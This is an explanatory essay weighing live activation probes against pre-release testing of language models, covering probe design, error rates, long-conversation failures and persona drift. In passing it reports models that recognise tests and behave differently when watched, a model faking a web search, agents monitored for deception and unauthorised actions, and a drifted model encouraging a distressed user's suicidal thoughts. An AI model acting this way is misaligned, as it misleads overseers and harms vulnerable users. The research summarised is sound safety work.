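# Live activation monitoring as a substitute for testing language models before release

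## What is activation monitoring, and what would it replace?

Activation monitoring checks a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, while people are using it. A small classifier uses the numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation, called activations, to estimate how likely it is that something is going wrong, such as a user seeking help with a weapon or the model starting to encourage a distressed person's suicidal thoughts. When the estimate crosses a limit the developer has set, other software can block the reply, stop the conversation or send it to a more expensive checker.

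Developers test their models before launch and find many failures, but some appear only in long or unusual conversations that no tester thought to try. With a monitor, developers might catch these failures as they happen instead of trying to foresee every conversation that could cause one.

### From text to a score

Software first splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which recalculates every token's list using the tokens before it. The final layer produces the probabilities from which the system picks the next token. An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that the model computes for one token at one layer. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta has published for anyone to run, has 80 layers and several thousand numbers in each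 activation, so a chat of a thousand tokens produces hundreds of millions of numbers.

Nobody can make sense of these vectors by looking at them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call them opaque to a human reader, though rich in information about what the model is computing. A probe is a small classifier that extracts one piece of that information, such as whether the text concerns an attack on a computer network. The simplest sort, the linear probe, has one weight for each number in the activation. It multiplies each number by its weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

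score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, w is the list of weights, and b is the constant. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, which developers treat as a probability. The last step is to compare that probability with a threshold.

Take an activation of only three numbers, x = (2, 0.5, 1), with weights w = (1, −2, 0.5) and b = −0.5. The products are 2, −1 and 0.5, which sum to 1.5, and adding b gives a score of 1.0. The sigmoid of 1.0 is about 0.73. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would flag this token, but one with a threshold of 0.9 would not.

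Researchers differ on which layers to use. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared several layers of Llama 3.3 70B and chose one, the 31st of 80. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, joined the activations of all layers into one long vector. Their probe missed more attacks when it used fewer layers.

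### How a probe learns its weights

The weights come from labelled examples. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, for example, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had Claude models write about 70,000 prompts. Half were attempts to obtain information about building biological weapons, and half were harmless. They disguised some of the prompts in other languages, in ciphers or in the templates people use to trick chatbots. They then ran the prompts through the model they wanted to guard, recorded the activations and fitted the weights so that the probe's probabilities matched the labels as closely as possible.

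Training fits the weights through many small corrections. If the activation in the example above came from a harmless conversation, a probability of 0.73 is far too high, so the training procedure shifts each weight in proportion to the error and to the corresponding number in x. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become roughly (0.85, −2.04, 0.43) and b becomes −0.57, and the same activation yields a probability of 0.63. After thousands of such steps over many examples, the weights separate the two groups about as well as a weighted sum can.

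A probe therefore detects whatever the labels marked, and it may not detect anything else. McKenzie and colleagues labelled conversations by whether the stakes were high, as in a request for medical or investment advice, and their probe detects high stakes whether or not anyone is misbehaving.

Another problem is that a monitor acting mid-conversation must judge each token as it arrives, while training labels usually cover a whole exchange. If two exchanges open with the same innocent paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout that paragraph. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues addressed this by averaging scores over 16 consecutive tokens and by giving most weight in training to the stretches where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe could then give the innocent part a low score with almost no penalty.

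### One score for a whole conversation

A conversation of a thousand tokens gives a thousand token scores, and someone has to choose a rule for combining them, which researchers call pooling. Suppose that 990 tokens score 0.05, ten consecutive ones score 0.95, and the threshold is 0.8. The mean is about 0.06, so a monitor that uses it misses the harmful passage. The maximum is 0.95 and catches it, but a single stray token at 0.95 in a harmless conversation would set off the same alarm. An exponential moving average is a compromise. After each token, the monitor adds half the new score to half the previous average. One stray token raises this average only to 0.5, while a run of high scores raises it above 0.8 at the third token. This method also suits live use because the monitor has to store only one number between tokens.

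Some probes score only the last token. Developers cannot always change this choice after training. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained a probe on means and then scored conversations with a moving average, which worked considerably better than the mean. But *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that weights fitted at the last token did worse in every case when the researchers applied them to all tokens and kept the maximum score.

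### Three ways to count errors

Any threshold lets some harmful conversations through and stops some harmless ones. Three rates describe how a detector performs. The example below uses invented counts for a detector that has judged 10,000 conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

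The miss rate is the share of harmful conversations that the detector fails to flag, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The flag rate is the share of all conversations that it flags, here 179 of 10,000, or about 1.8%. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and the flag rate but raises the miss rate.

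On live traffic, an operator can directly measure only the flag rate (the bottom row), by counting alarms. Measuring the other two rates requires someone to establish which conversations were actually harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% on real Claude traffic, which means their system would have refused one query in two thousand. At that rate the system would rarely inconvenience users, but the figure doesn't show the miss rate, since a detector that never fires has a flag rate of zero.

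A probe's miss rate and false positive rate on labelled data can depend heavily on the pooling rule. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their linear probe with mean pooling missed about 14% of short attack prompts and 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts. A linear probe with an exponential average missed under 2% of the attacks in very long prompts, but it flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The design they preferred learns which tokens to weight, averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks in very long prompts and flagged about 1% of the harmless long prompts.

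Even that probe missed 26% of the attacks that began innocently and turned malicious over several turns. Scoring a conversation by its worst few tokens is also not always the best rule. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, averaging across all tokens did nearly as well as the best learned weighting, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on nearly all of its words.

### What happens before release, and what a monitor does instead

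Testing before release has three main parts. Developers run the model on test sets, which are fixed collections of prompts with a way of grading the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model, covers tests of safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty and behaviour in tasks where the model acts on its own. Developers also hire people to attack the system, which is called red-teaming. Finally, they may stage the rollout by releasing the model to a small group first and widening access if no serious problems appear.

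Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a version of each, although they were testing a safeguard rather than a model. They compared classifiers on some 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, setting each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break the finished system and found one serious weakness. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the team ran the system in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic to see what it would have refused. A live monitor therefore also needs testing before release.

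Testers examine a limited sample of conversations before release, but they can check each one for many kinds of fault, without time pressure or risk to users. A live monitor covers every conversation users have, including those no tester would have invented, but it checks only for the properties its probes detect, and only once the conversation is under way. A test may lead a developer to retrain the model or postpone the launch, whereas a monitor's alarm affects one conversation and leaves the model unchanged.

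Activations can be read both in testing before release and in live monitoring, which runs on real users' conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the activations suggested that the model was treating the exchange as a test, although its written output never mentioned one.

### Misuse and drift

A probe might watch for two things, which discussions of live monitoring often conflate. One is misuse, in which a user tries to get the model to do something harmful, such as explain how to make a nerve agent, and may disguise the request. The other is the model's drift away from the character its developer trained it to present. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) call this persona drift in *The Assistant Axis*. They measure it along a direction in activation space, also called the Assistant Axis, that tracks how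 close a response is to the model's default character. They found drift mostly in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in ones that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B moved away from its usual character during a conversation with a simulated user in distress and ended by encouraging suicidal ideation.

A probe that looks for malicious requests probably would not have fired in that example, because the user was not attacking anything and the problem was in the model's replies. The remedy also differs, because refusing to answer makes sense when someone asks for a weapon but could harm someone who is desperate.

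Most of the production probes that researchers have described are designed to detect misuse. Kramár and colleagues focused on cyberattacks and studied only user inputs, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes on Claude's internal activity to flag potential misuse and manage cybersecurity risks. Lu and colleagues experimented on three openly available models but did not run a monitor on a public service.

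OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a recent exception, an internal system that monitors the company's own models for misconduct and uses activation probes in its first layer. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the system checks for problems such as deception and unauthorised actions by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Such misconduct is closer to drift than to misuse, since the fault lies with the model. But a probe trained on agents breaking out of restricted environments may not detect a chatbot losing its character after two hours of intimate talk.

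### Adding to tests, cutting them, or replacing them

People who favour live monitoring may be making any of three claims, and evidence that supports one can be far too weak to support the next.

The most modest claim is that monitoring adds to testing. The developer runs the same tests as before, and the monitor catches some of what they miss. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 paper, takes a similar view, describing monitors as a "second layer of defense". So does Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He explains that his team at Anthropic now prioritizes methods that inspect activations directly because checks on models' words may catch less as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That is a reason to improve monitoring, but he does not present it as a reason to test less. To support the claim that monitoring adds to testing, a monitor need only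 catch some harmful conversations while remaining practical to run.

A bolder claim is that monitoring lets developers test less. A developer might skip simulating conversations of several hundred turns before launch and rely on a monitor to interrupt real conversations that become harmful. The monitor would then have to catch the same failures those tests would have found, early enough to prevent the harm.

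The boldest claim is that monitoring replaces testing. The monitor would then have to detect failures that nobody has described, from the first day of release, with no earlier check to fall back on. The developer would also need a way to measure how often the monitor misses failures, which can't be done from live traffic alone.

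## Why might testing before release be unable to cover long conversations?

The case for replacing tests with a live monitor has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A conversation can continue in so many ways that no tester can list them all.
2. Some failures appear only after many earlier turns, so short tests miss them.
3. Testers, and the programs that imitate users for them, do not talk to a chatbot the way its users do.
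4. The model computes activations in every live conversation, and a probe can read them at little extra cost.
5. Developers should therefore move their effort from pre-release coverage, meaning the share of real situations that testing has examined, to live detection.

This argument combines points that different researchers have made, but none of them draws its conclusion. Lu and colleagues, whose Assistant Axis would be an obvious tool for such a monitor, suggest only that live readings of it "could complement behavioral evaluations".

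### Listing conversations and sampling them

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tried to examine every path a conversation could take if the model and a simulated user each had only two possible messages at every turn. They could not practically go past 11 messages, which produced 2^11, or 2,048, paths. At 101 messages there would be about 2.5 × 10^30 paths, and real users have far more than two possible messages at each turn.

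Nobody can list that many conversations, but testers can sample them. A pollster doesn't interview every voter, and the accuracy of a poll depends on how many people the pollster interviews much more than on the size of the country. The same holds for failures. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, and a tester draws n conversations independently from the same mix that users will produce. The chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

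(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A thousand tests without a failure therefore give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. This bound is the same whether a thousand or 10^30 conversations are possible.

Rarity is a bigger obstacle than branching. To show that a model fails in fewer than 1 of 100,000 conversations, a developer needs about 300,000 tests with no failures. A chatbot that failed once in 100,000 conversations and held ten million a day would still fail 100 times a day. Test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*).

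A representative set of tests may include too few long conversations to show how often a model fails in them. Suppose long conversations make up 1% of all conversations, close to the share Microsoft gave for its Bing chatbot in early 2023. A representative set of 10,000 tests then contains about 100 long ones. If the model passes every test, its overall failure rate is probably below 0.03%, but its failure rate in long conversations could still be about 3%. A model that fails in one out of 50 long conversations would pass all 100 about 13% of the time.

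Testers can fix this by making long conversations a higher share of their tests than they are of real use. If all 10,000 tests are long and none fails, that bounds the failure rate among long conversations at 0.03%, and testers can still estimate the overall rate by giving those results a weight of 1%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of skewed sampling for rare failures. But testers can only oversample features they have thought of, and they are much more likely to think of length than of a user who has stopped sleeping and believes the model is conscious.

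Testers can also learn more from each test than whether the model passed. A query that the model refuses in one test might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues estimated this probability for each query, then looked at how the highest probability in a sample rises as the sample grows. Suppose 1 query in 100 has at least a 10^−6 chance of producing harm, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under their method, it shrinks by the same proportion with each further factor of ten, so 1 query in 10,000 should have at least a 10^−2.7 chance, or about 1 in 500, and 1 in 100,000 should have at least about a 1 in 60 chance.

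Misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to estimate the risk among 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. This approach requires far fewer tests, but it works only if the test queries come from the same mix as the real ones. The misuse forecasts also covered only single queries, not long conversations.

### How much depends on the earlier turns

Salmani and Lewis also ran sampled conversations of up to 101 messages. They tested three openly available models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing the request, and a separate classifier checked every reply for safety. The table shows the share of replies classified as safe.

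| Model and request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In every row, roughly 70% of the total fall came by the sixth reply, so a developer could have found the weakness without running long conversations, although testing only the first reply would have been badly misleading. The experiment also doesn't show that length caused the fall, as Salmani and Lewis acknowledge, because the user's repeated demands and the model's earlier concessions accumulate as the conversation gets longer.

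In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusions, from using chatbots. They gave current models excerpts of up to 20 messages, as if those models had written the chatbot's side, and had another model judge the next reply. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. Including 350 earlier messages from the same conversation raised this rate to 41.1%. The effect of extra history varied for other behaviours. A further 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points but had no clear effect on flattery.

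The failure rate was already high with 20 messages, and it was higher with the longer history. This suggests that short tests can also find such failures. However, the short excerpts came from long conversations, and a tester writing from scratch might never have produced them.

In a related study of persona drift, Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message in simulated conversations accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. If that is right, testers can reproduce much of the drift by starting with the kind of message that people send late in a conversation. But they still have to know what people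 send at that point, which depends on what the model has already told them.

### Do long conversations settle into patterns?

Testing would be easier still if long conversations tended to end in the same few states, because testers could then examine those states and ignore most of the ways of reaching them. *Drift No More?* (2025) offers some support for this. It tracked how far models' output diverged over many turns of text rewriting and simulated customer service. The divergence levelled off instead of growing without limit, and interventions such as reminders could change the level at which it settled.

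Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for the endpoints themselves. An attractor is a state towards which a system tends from many starting points. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, first against copies of themselves and then against other models. A separate program turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, so that similar replies lay close together. (These numbers describe the finished text and are not the model's activations.)

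When a model debated itself, its final replies clustered in a region distinct from other models' replies, whatever the topic. On the researchers' measure, the distance from each model's region to the nearest other model's was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread within its own. The regions also appeared when the researchers removed the debating roles and when they repeated some of the debates with different random seeds. Anthropic had already seen an extreme case. Ko and Geiping recount that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to a kind of symbolic mysticism.

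A few dozen long runs would reveal a pattern that common, but the pattern changes with the other speaker. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself, and 68% closer for one pair. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partners' regions, while Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. Users are partners too, and they vary far more than seven or eight language models do. The study had no human participants, and it does not show whether a model would produce harmful replies if a user drew it away from its usual pattern. The results support running long conversations with many kinds of simulated user before release. These tests will expose a model's habits but probably not a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

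### How simulated users differ from real ones

Simulation is the only practical way to produce long test conversations by the thousand, but simulated users are too easy to deal with. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations on the same tasks. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators built by prompting a general-purpose model wrote between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users also volunteered more about themselves, expressed more joy and gave much more positive feedback. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 451 human participants with 31 simulators, also found that the simulators cooperated so readily that AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

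This undermines the 3/n calculation, since 300,000 failure-free conversations with agreeable users bound the failure rate only for agreeable users. Testers can tell a simulator to be difficult, as Salmani and Lewis did, and they will find more failures, but they won't know how often real users would encounter them.

Models can also often tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real traffic. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each conventional test, but only about 5% of real conversations. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

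### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid most of these problems by using messages from real users. They sample user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep the conversation up to that point, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then count the failures, and after release the researchers run the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

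Sampling messages rather than conversations gives long conversations extra weight. If 1% of conversations have 100 user messages each and the rest have five, the long ones supply about 17% of all user messages.

Across 60 comparisons, forecast and actual failure rates were strongly correlated (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When a type of failure became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search, and this occurred 35 times per 100,000 instead of the predicted 1.7. Over all 20 types of failure, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming the rates would not change from the previous model.

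Replaying real conversations with the new model is the best reply to the claim that test conversations must differ from real ones, but it has gaps for long conversations. The new model writes only one reply, in a history that an older model helped to create, so a replay can't show where the new model would have led the user over the next hundred turns. In preliminary trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That is reassuring about common failures, but an average could easily hide a slow, rare one. Moore and colleagues also warn that replays leave out memory and other features of the real product, which may make models look safer. And a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

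### Do available activations justify fewer tests?

A developer running its own model already has the activations, and a probe adds little computation. A company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model usually can't read the activations. Even the developer needs labelled examples of the problem a probe should detect.

A monitor is still worth adding for the rare failures that hundreds of thousands of tests miss, since it will be running when they happen. But those rare failures don't justify cutting tests that do find failures, such as six-reply conversations under pressure or replays of real chats.

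The 3/n rule also applies to the monitor. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of harmful long conversations, a developer needs about 300 independent examples, and the monitor must catch every one. Those examples must come from testing or from users the chatbot has already harmed.

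## How can drift be read from a model's activations?

Developers can build a drift detector without any harmful conversations, though they need such conversations to measure how often a monitor misses them. Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis by comparing a model's activations when it behaves normally with those when it plays other characters. A reply's position on this axis indicates how far the model has moved from its default character. Whether this helps a monitor depends on what moves a model away from that character and how often it then does harm.

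### Building the axis

The researchers followed the same steps for three models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

1. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, oracle and ghost, and produced five instructions for playing each one. They also produced 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work.
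2. They asked the model every question under each of a role's five instructions, which gave 1,200 responses per role.
3. Models do not always play along, so another model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged whether each response was fully, partly or not at all in character.
4. For each role, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of the responses that were in character. A role needed at least ten such responses to count.
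5. They asked the same 240 questions without a role, either with no instruction or with one such as "Respond as yourself", and averaged the activations from those 1,200 responses too.

The axis is the difference between the two averages:

axis = mean default activation − mean role activation

The role average includes only responses that were fully in character. Each layer of the model has its own axis, and most measurements come from the middle layer.

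If activations had only two numbers, with a default mean of (4, 1) and a role mean of (1, 3), the axis would be the default mean minus the role mean, or (3, −2). Its length would be √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. To find a new reply's position on the axis, which researchers call its projection, software averages the activations over the reply's tokens, multiplies each number by the matching number in the axis, adds the products and divides by the length. A reply that averages (2, 2) has a projection of (6 − 4) / 3.6, or about 0.55. The default mean is at 2.8 and the role mean at −0.8, so this reply is somewhat closer to the role mean.

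The calculation is the same weighted sum that a linear probe uses, but the weights come from a subtraction, and nobody has to label behaviour as good or bad.

Subtracting any two averages gives a direction, so the axis could have been an accident of which roles were on the list. To check this, the researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the role vectors without the default. The strongest direction ran from bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end to reviewers, evaluators and consultants at the other, and it ordered the roles in nearly the same way in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The default lay almost at the consultants' end of this direction, but much nearer the middle of the next nine.

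Moving a model's activations along the axis also changed its behaviour. Pushing Qwen's activations away from the default made it more likely to claim a birthplace and years of work experience when asked to play a professional. Pushing the models towards the default reduced their harmful answers to prompts that cast them as villains.

A developer could build such an axis quickly. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the procedure on Qwen 3 32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) gives an idea of the computing time. It used the same 240 questions to look for a different direction among social roles. Generating about 91,000 responses from a model with 8 billion parameters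 and recording the activations took 20 to 30 hours on a single graphics processor.

### Which conversations caused drift

Lu and colleagues then followed the projection through conversations in four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. For each domain, they invented five users with 20 topics each and generated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, with a second model playing the user. They repeated the experiment with three different models as the user (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5), in case one of them behaved unusually, and people read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

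In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted only slightly and stayed within their usual range. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, the average projection fell a long way towards the role-playing end. This happened in all three models with all three simulated users, although none of the users was trying to trick the model.

The researchers also grouped user messages by meaning and looked at which groups came before the lowest projections. In some of these groups, users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings or describe what it felt. In others, they disclosed distress, such as a user whose hands had shaken badly in a pottery class, or asked for writing in a particular voice. The highest projections followed technical questions, editing requests and other bounded tasks.

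A novelist who asks for a rougher, more ironic voice wants the model to leave its default manner, so a monitor that treated every low projection as a fault would interrupt her needlessly. The experiment also had no human users, so it can't show how often ordinary conversations contain the messages that cause drift.

### Does drift accumulate?

Anthropic's plain-language account of the research describes the models as "steadily" drifting away in these conversations, which suggests a gradual build-up. The published curves are averages over many conversations, so they would decline smoothly even if the drift in each conversation were sudden and came at a different turn.

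By contrast, Lu and colleagues found that a reply's position depends mostly on the latest message. They used a small language model to turn 15,000 user messages per tested model into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then fitted a regression to predict the next reply's projection. R², the share of variation that the message explained, was 0.53 to 0.77 for the projection but only 0.10 for its change since the previous reply.

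What a monitor can do depends on whether drift is a reaction to the latest message or builds up over the conversation. Suppose every distressed message produces a projection of 1 and every coding question a projection of 3, whatever came before. The projection would drop at the first distressed message and recover at the next coding question, so the monitor could assess each reply separately. Now suppose each distressed message lowers the projection by 0.2 and the loss persists. The projection would take ten messages to fall from 3 to 1, so a monitor could give warning several turns ahead, but changing the subject would not restore the projection.

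In one of the researchers' conversations, Qwen's drift looks more like a reaction to the current questions than a gradual build-up. They had told Qwen to play a broker of insider tips, and it consistently answered early unethical requests. A run of ordinary how-to questions then brought its projection back to the usual range, after which it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated trials.

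The regression is weaker evidence than it seems. If the projection depended only on the latest message, a distressed message would change it by −2 after a coding question and by 0 after another distressed message. The latest message would then predict the change poorly even if it completely determined the position, so the low R² for change does not rule out a build-up. The high R² for position does not rule one out either, because people write differently late in an intense conversation, and a late message partly reveals how far the conversation has gone. The researchers note that each user message depends on the conversation before it.

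A better test keeps the last message the same and varies the history. Moore and colleagues did something close to this when they restored earlier messages to their transcripts, and the models then failed more often to discourage self-harm. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 57 long working sessions, most of them coding, that users of AI agents had donated. They copied each session at several points and, in each copy, asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to an assistant's usual manner, which includes disclaiming personal preferences.

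After one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after filler, so the history affected the answer even though the question was the same. This is compatible with the nearly flat coding curves in the earlier experiment, where the models were answering questions about code, not about themselves.

But when Ding and colleagues tracked Claude Sonnet 5 across all 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and shrank slightly afterwards. Shuffled sessions and extracts from unrelated ones had much the same effect as the real history, so the kind of material seems to matter more than the order of events. The size of the gap is uncertain, because five judge models disagreed even about whether Claude Sonnet 5's average score had fallen or risen. The test also measures the manner of an answer, such as whether the assistant admits to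 liking Python, so a gap does not by itself show harm.

These results most likely mean that the kind of conversation shifts a model early and the latest message then moves it around that level. If so, a monitor could detect drift within a few turns but should not rely on a long, gradual decline as a warning sign. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) uses a mathematical model to predict a different pattern, in which a single user message can trigger bad behaviour, which then tends to persist. In that case, catching the first bad reply would be much more useful, since several others would probably follow.

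### How closely drift tracks harm

To test whether distance from the default predicts harm, Lu and colleagues combined 275 role instructions with 10 unrelated questions, which gave 2,750 opening turns spread along the axis. They followed each opening with each of 440 harmful requests, such as how to run a ransomware attack. They then compared each opening reply's projection onto the axis with the share of requests that drew a harmful answer after it.

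The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, which means the projection explained about 15% to 27% of the differences in harmful answers between openings. Much of the rest must depend on which character the model was playing. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

A single axis cannot separate such characters, because a projection discards everything at right angles to the axis. In the two-number example, replies at (2, 2) and (4, 5) have the same projection of 0.55, although they are as far apart as the default and the average role. Adding more directions would help but may still miss part of a model's character. Lu and colleagues consider it likely that the default character does not correspond fully to one linear direction, and that part of it is stored in the model's weights without appearing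 in the activations.

Conversations that opened with a high projection, near the model's default, very rarely led to harmful answers, while those that opened far from it sometimes did. A monitor could therefore treat a high projection as mild reassurance and a low one as a reason to look more closely. Stopping a conversation on a low projection alone would also cut off harmless personas, such as an angel.

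Even the reassurance has been shown only for attempts at misuse, in an experiment where the models had left their default character because someone told them to. For companion chatbots that slide into encouraging a lonely user's suicidal thoughts, the evidence consists of a few individual conversations, with no measured rate of harm at each projection. A model can also do damage without leaving its default character, for instance by giving the wrong dose of a drug in the calm tone of a consultant.

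### Persona vectors

Another way to tell a kind persona from a malicious one is to measure cruelty directly. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to track named traits, including sycophancy (a tendency to flatter users and agree with them) and hallucination (a tendency to make things up). The researcher has a model answer questions while displaying a trait and while avoiding it, then subtracts the average activation for the second set of answers from the average for the first. Projecting the activations from a new reply onto this difference shows how strongly the trait is present.

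The method needs far fewer responses than the Assistant Axis. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which applied it to the small open model OLMo-3 7B, used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction to display a trait, for a total of 100 responses. The method requires a clear definition of the trait, because a judge model scores how strongly each answer shows it. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), the judge scores each answer from 0 to 100. Its instructions, adapted from the original method, define a sycophantic answer as one that puts pleasing the user first, through excessive agreement, praise and validation.

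A monitor can track one general measure of drift or several specific ones. An operator would learn more about what has gone wrong from a rise along a sycophancy vector than from a fall along the Assistant Axis. But the sycophancy vector would reveal nothing about a trait that nobody had thought to define. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the same contrast between searching for traits one at a time and mapping the whole range of characters a model can play.

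The two approaches overlap. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) made Gemma and Qwen less sycophantic using the vectors that Lu and colleagues had computed for individual roles. These worked about as well as a vector built for that purpose. This shows that roles and traits share directions that can change behaviour, but it doesn't show that a role vector would detect sycophancy equally well in a live conversation.

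A trait vector's scores can be hard to interpret even when the vector works perfectly on the examples used to check it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) extracted eight trait directions from Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model than those in the Assistant Axis experiments. On held-out examples, every direction ranked all the answers with the trait above all those without it. The paper then used the directions to compare two sets of training documents that taught a model the same false facts in different ways. One set scored higher on sycophancy for all seven facts, but lower on evil and callousness. No other trait separated the sets on every fact, yet the paper describes sycophancy as the hardest trait to treat as a clean sign of misalignment. An operator monitoring eight such scores in live chats could see similarly conflicting results and have far less time to interpret them.

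### Newer models and other languages

The three models in the Assistant Axis experiments were well behind the leading systems of their time. They are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and they answered without first writing out their reasoning. Lu and colleagues call for repeats on models that reason before answering and on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the drift experiment that reads the activations of either kind of model.

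*ContextEcho* covers newer models, but only through their text. In additional tests from September 2026, Ding and colleagues found a gap of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, the largest of any model they had tested at scale. The gap was 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and close to zero for GPT-6. Newer models can evidently still shift, and models from the same developer can differ widely.

In the same study, Ding and colleagues pushed the activations of Qwen 3 32B back along the published Assistant Axis after a long coding session. The projection recovered, but the model's answers did not return to an assistant's usual manner, and their scores fell slightly as the projection rose. The researchers tried only one layer and three strengths, and they did not check whether the intervention had made the answers less fluent. Still, the result suggests that a normal projection does not prove that a model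 is behaving normally.

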